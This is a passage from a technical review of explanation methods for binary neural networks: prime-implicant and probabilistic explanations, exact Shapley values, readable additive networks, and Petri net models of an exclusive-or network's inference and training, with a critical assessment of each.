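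They also compute essential features, the values that all inputs with a given outcome share. These values are necessary for the outcome, whereas a prime-implicant explanation is sufficient for it. Hidden neuron 1 outputs −1 only on (+1, −1), so both values are essential for that output. The full exclusive-or network predicts −1 on (−1, −1) and (+1, +1), which have no value in common, so it has no essential features for −1.

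When at most four pixels can be flipped, the method may call a pixel essential even if it has no effect on the network. If a particular misclassification takes all four flips, every other pixel keeps its original value because no flips are left, so the method would call all of them essential.

### Shorter reasons with a weaker guarantee

Logical reasons can be too long for a person to take in. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, therefore require only that a large enough share of the inputs that match the explanation get the same prediction. With a threshold of 0.95, for example, up to 5 per cent of those inputs may get a different prediction.

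The weaker guarantee makes the search harder, because fixing another value can lower the share of inputs that give the same output. For example, hidden neuron 1 outputs +1 on the input (−1, −1). With nothing fixed, it outputs +1 on three quarters of all inputs. Fixing x₂ = −1 lowers this share to one half, while fixing x₁ = −1 raises it to one. A program therefore can't rely on removing one value at a time to find the smallest possible explanation.

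Izza and colleagues accept any explanation from which no single value can be removed, even if a shorter one exists. In their example of a decision tree with a threshold of 0.7, one feature alone reaches 0.7. A program that removes this feature first ends with a two-feature explanation, because the other two features reach 0.75 together but neither reaches 0.7 alone.

For binary networks, they report that this approach shortened explanations by one third to two thirds, so an explanation of 300 pixels would still have at least 100. The approach does not shorten explanations of exclusive-or, because fixing a single input leaves the share at one half. It can also shorten explanations too much. At a threshold of 0.7, the empty explanation is enough for neuron 1's output of +1, because the neuron outputs +1 for most inputs. Like Baluta and colleagues' counts, the share gives unrealistic combinations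 of values as much weight as realistic ones.

### Exact Shapley values

A Shapley value seems to require an average for every possible set of revealed features, and with 100 features there are about 10³⁰ sets. But a set's weight in the final average depends only on its size. On a decision diagram, a program can therefore keep one running total at each node for each number of revealed features:

1. At a leaf, the total is the output.
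2. At a node that tests a revealed feature, the program takes the total from the branch for that feature's actual value.
3. At a node that tests a hidden feature, it averages the totals of the two branches.
4. To get a feature's Shapley value, it does this once with the feature always revealed and once with it always hidden, and averages the differences using the weights for each set size.

With 100 features and 10,000 nodes, this takes roughly a million totals per feature for each of the two runs. Where a path skips a feature, the program also has to count the ways of revealing it. Building the diagram is still harder than doing this calculation. The calculation is exact if the features are independent and hidden ones are equally likely to be −1 or +1.

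An exact Shapley value can still differ from the logical reason. The table compares three accounts of why neuron 1 outputs +1 on the input (−1, −1). The second is formal feature attribution, which Izza and colleagues define as the share of a decision's prime-implicant explanations that contain a given feature.

| Account | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Prime-implicant explanation | x₁ = −1 is enough | not needed |
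| Formal feature attribution | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ¾ | −¼ |

Since x₁ = −1 settles the output, x₂ makes no difference here. But x₂ still gets a Shapley value of −¼, because when x₁ is unknown, x₂ = −1 makes an output of +1 less likely. Both accounts are correct, and the logical one is the right choice for someone who wants to know whether changing x₂ would affect this output.

### Networks small enough to read

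Leblanc and Germain train a network that a person can read, so it needs no separate explanation. Their algorithm adds hidden neurons one at a time, without a surrogate gradient. For each one, it fits a sparse linear model to the remaining errors, picks the threshold that best separates large errors from small ones, and sets the output weight to correct the average error on each side. In their experiments, each first-layer neuron reads at most two features.

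Their house-price network, in hundreds of thousands of dollars, is the following sum, in which a term counts only if its condition holds:

- 1.00 in every case
- 1.27 if income > 65.46
- 1.01 if 0.59 × age + income > 63.56
- 0.60 if income > 28.20
- 0.36 if bedrooms > 622
- 0.27 if age > 20

Income is the median household income in a block, in thousands of dollars, age is the median age of its houses, and bedrooms is the total number of bedrooms in the block. For an income of 40, an age of 39 and 500 bedrooms, the prediction is 1.00 + 0.60 + 0.27 = 1.87, or $187,000. At an age of 40, the third condition also holds and the prediction jumps to $288,000. The jump is as abrupt as in any binary network, but a reader can see which condition causes it and judge whether it makes sense.

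The account is completely faithful because it is the network itself, but a network whose account is short enough to read is less accurate. Leblanc and Germain stopped adding neurons when the network was as accurate as a small decision tree with three levels of tests. Their most accurate network for the same data had 158 hidden neurons, so its account would be a very long sum.

They add Shapley values to show which features, neurons and connections matter most. The output is a sum over the hidden neurons, and the Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values. The program can therefore treat each neuron separately and ignore features that aren't inputs to it. The amount of computation grows exponentially only with the number of inputs per neuron, so with at most two inputs it is small. The method works because the network has one hidden layer and few connections, and it doesn't require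 binary activations. It would save no computation for a dense neuron with 784 inputs.

The same breakdown works for the output sum of the exclusive-or network. On the input (−1, −1), x₂ contributes +¼ through neuron 1 and −¾ through neuron 2, for a total of −½. Most of the influence of x₂ therefore passes through neuron 2, though this again describes averages. Leblanc and Germain's importance scores use absolute values, which would give x₂ a score of 1 instead of ½. Their scores show how much a feature affects the neurons, even where its effects on the prediction cancel.

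### The Petri net of the exclusive-or network

The accounts so far describe what a network computes, while a Petri net also represents the steps. It consists of places, which can hold tokens, and transitions, which move them. A transition can fire when each of its input places holds a token. It then removes those tokens and puts one in each of its output places. Chan and colleagues translate the exclusive-or network as follows:

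1. Each input has one place for −1 and one for +1, and a token marks its current value.
2. Each multiplication has four transitions, one for each combination of input and weight. A permanent token marks the trained weight, so only the transition for the actual combination can fire.
3. The products move a token to one of three places, for the sums −2, 0 and +2.
4. A sign transition moves the token from the sum to the neuron's output of −1 or +1.
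5. The output neuron multiplies, adds and applies the sign in the same way.

The complete model has 66 places and 60 transitions and is 1-safe, which means no place ever holds more than one token. Chan and colleagues ran it on all four inputs and got the right prediction each time. They also used a verification tool to confirm that no order of events leads to a wrong prediction. The check is complete for this network, but they have not yet proved that the translation is correct for every network.

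They trace the changed decision to neuron 2 by comparing the transitions that fire for (−1, −1) with those that fire for (−1, +1). Each hidden neuron fires a different sign transition for the two inputs, but only neuron 2's output changes.

### What the trace adds to the activations

An engineer could reach the same conclusion by printing the sums and activations in both runs. Chan and colleagues argue that activation values show only each neuron's output, while the trace also shows which steps depend on which. But the engineer already knows the network's connections. Together with the weights and the input, these determine every product, sum and sign in the trace. The trace also orders the events, but the two hidden neurons work independently, so it doesn't matter which fires first.

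The trace adds no information about why the prediction changed, though it puts the existing information in a more convenient form. A tool can search a Petri net for forbidden sequences of events, such as an output that appears before all the inputs have arrived. This could be valuable for asynchronous circuits, in which no central clock keeps the steps in order, but it isn't a reason to prefer a trace for explaining why the prediction changed.

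A trace also can't always identify the neuron responsible for a changed prediction. In the example, only one hidden neuron switches, so the change must have passed through it. In a wide layer, one flipped input could switch a hundred neurons, and the trace would list them all. To find which ones matter, an engineer would have to set each switched neuron back to its old value and see whether the old prediction returns. If two neurons had each been enough to change the prediction, resetting either one alone would have no effect, so the engineer would have to test them in combination. These tests work equally well without a Petri net.

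The length of the traces is another difficulty. The exclusive-or trace has twelve events, not counting those that load the inputs. One run of Zhang and colleagues' network, with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, would include about 47,000 multiplications. Chan and colleagues compared their traces by hand and left automation to future work. They expect the verification tool to be the main obstacle, because the number of reachable states can grow much faster than the model.

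### The Petri net of training

In earlier work, Tarraf and colleagues also modelled the training of an exclusive-or network. Their Petri net has 8,243 places, 12,598 transitions and 71,370 arcs, a total of 92,211 elements for six weights. About 90 per cent of these elements belong to the weight updates, because the latent weights are 32-bit floating-point numbers that the model has to compare, shift and subtract bit by bit. Most of the size therefore comes from real-valued arithmetic rather than the binary network.

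Tarraf and colleagues estimate that the model of a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and ten outputs would have 2.343 billion elements. The network's binary weights would fit in 13 kilobytes. They call this growth a combinatorial explosion, but their figures are proportional to the number of weights, at about 23,053 elements each. They get this number by dividing the size of the exclusive-or model by four, although the exclusive-or network has six weights. Dividing by six would lower the estimate to about 1.56 billion. The true figure could also be higher, because the estimate ignores that a neuron with 784 inputs has 785 possible sums, while one with two inputs has three. Either way, the model would be too large for anyone to inspect directly.

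The Petri net model also doesn't reproduce the training it is supposed to explain. Tarraf and colleagues ran it for 100 epochs (passes through the four training examples) and compared its average loss with that of an ordinary program that started from the same weights. The losses matched until around epoch 3, and by the end the Petri net's was about 10 per cent lower. A faithful model would have had the same loss as the program, so the lower loss is not an advantage. Tarraf and colleagues trace the difference to the weight updates.

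This happened even though the model had passed all its formal checks, which covered properties such as 1-safety and freedom from deadlock. A model can have these properties and still subtract two numbers incorrectly. The Petri net's traces record exactly what the net did, but after epoch 3 they no longer explain what the original program did. The inference model is more trustworthy because Chan and colleagues compared its predictions with the network's on every possible input.

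### Use to a person

There is little evidence about whether any of these methods helps people. Shi and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2021), Leblanc and Germain, and both Petri net papers report no tests with users. Leblanc and Germain judge interpretability by what a non-expert can understand, but they don't report asking any non-experts about their own network. Izza and colleagues justify shorter explanations by the limits of human cognition, but a shorter explanation isn't always easier to understand. For example, the condition "at least 50 of these 100 inputs match" is a simple idea, even though it is long when all the inputs are listed.

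The explanation a person needs also depends on the task. Someone who wants to know how a house price would change can work it out from Leblanc and Germain's sum. A developer looking for flaws can learn a lot from the three pixels that guarantee a 0, but can't use them to predict what the network does with images that lack those pixels. An engineer can see from a trace to neuron 2 where a change happened, but not whether it was a fault. Neuron 2 worked correctly in the exclusive-or network. In a digit classifier, the neuron would be a count over hundreds of pixels, and the engineer would learn nothing from its name alone.

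Researchers could test this fairly easily. They could plant a fault in a small binary network, give some engineers the activations from two runs and others the Petri net trace, and measure how often and how quickly each group finds the fault. To test prime-implicant explanations and Shapley values, they could ask people to predict the network's output after a stated change to the input, then check the predictions by running the network.
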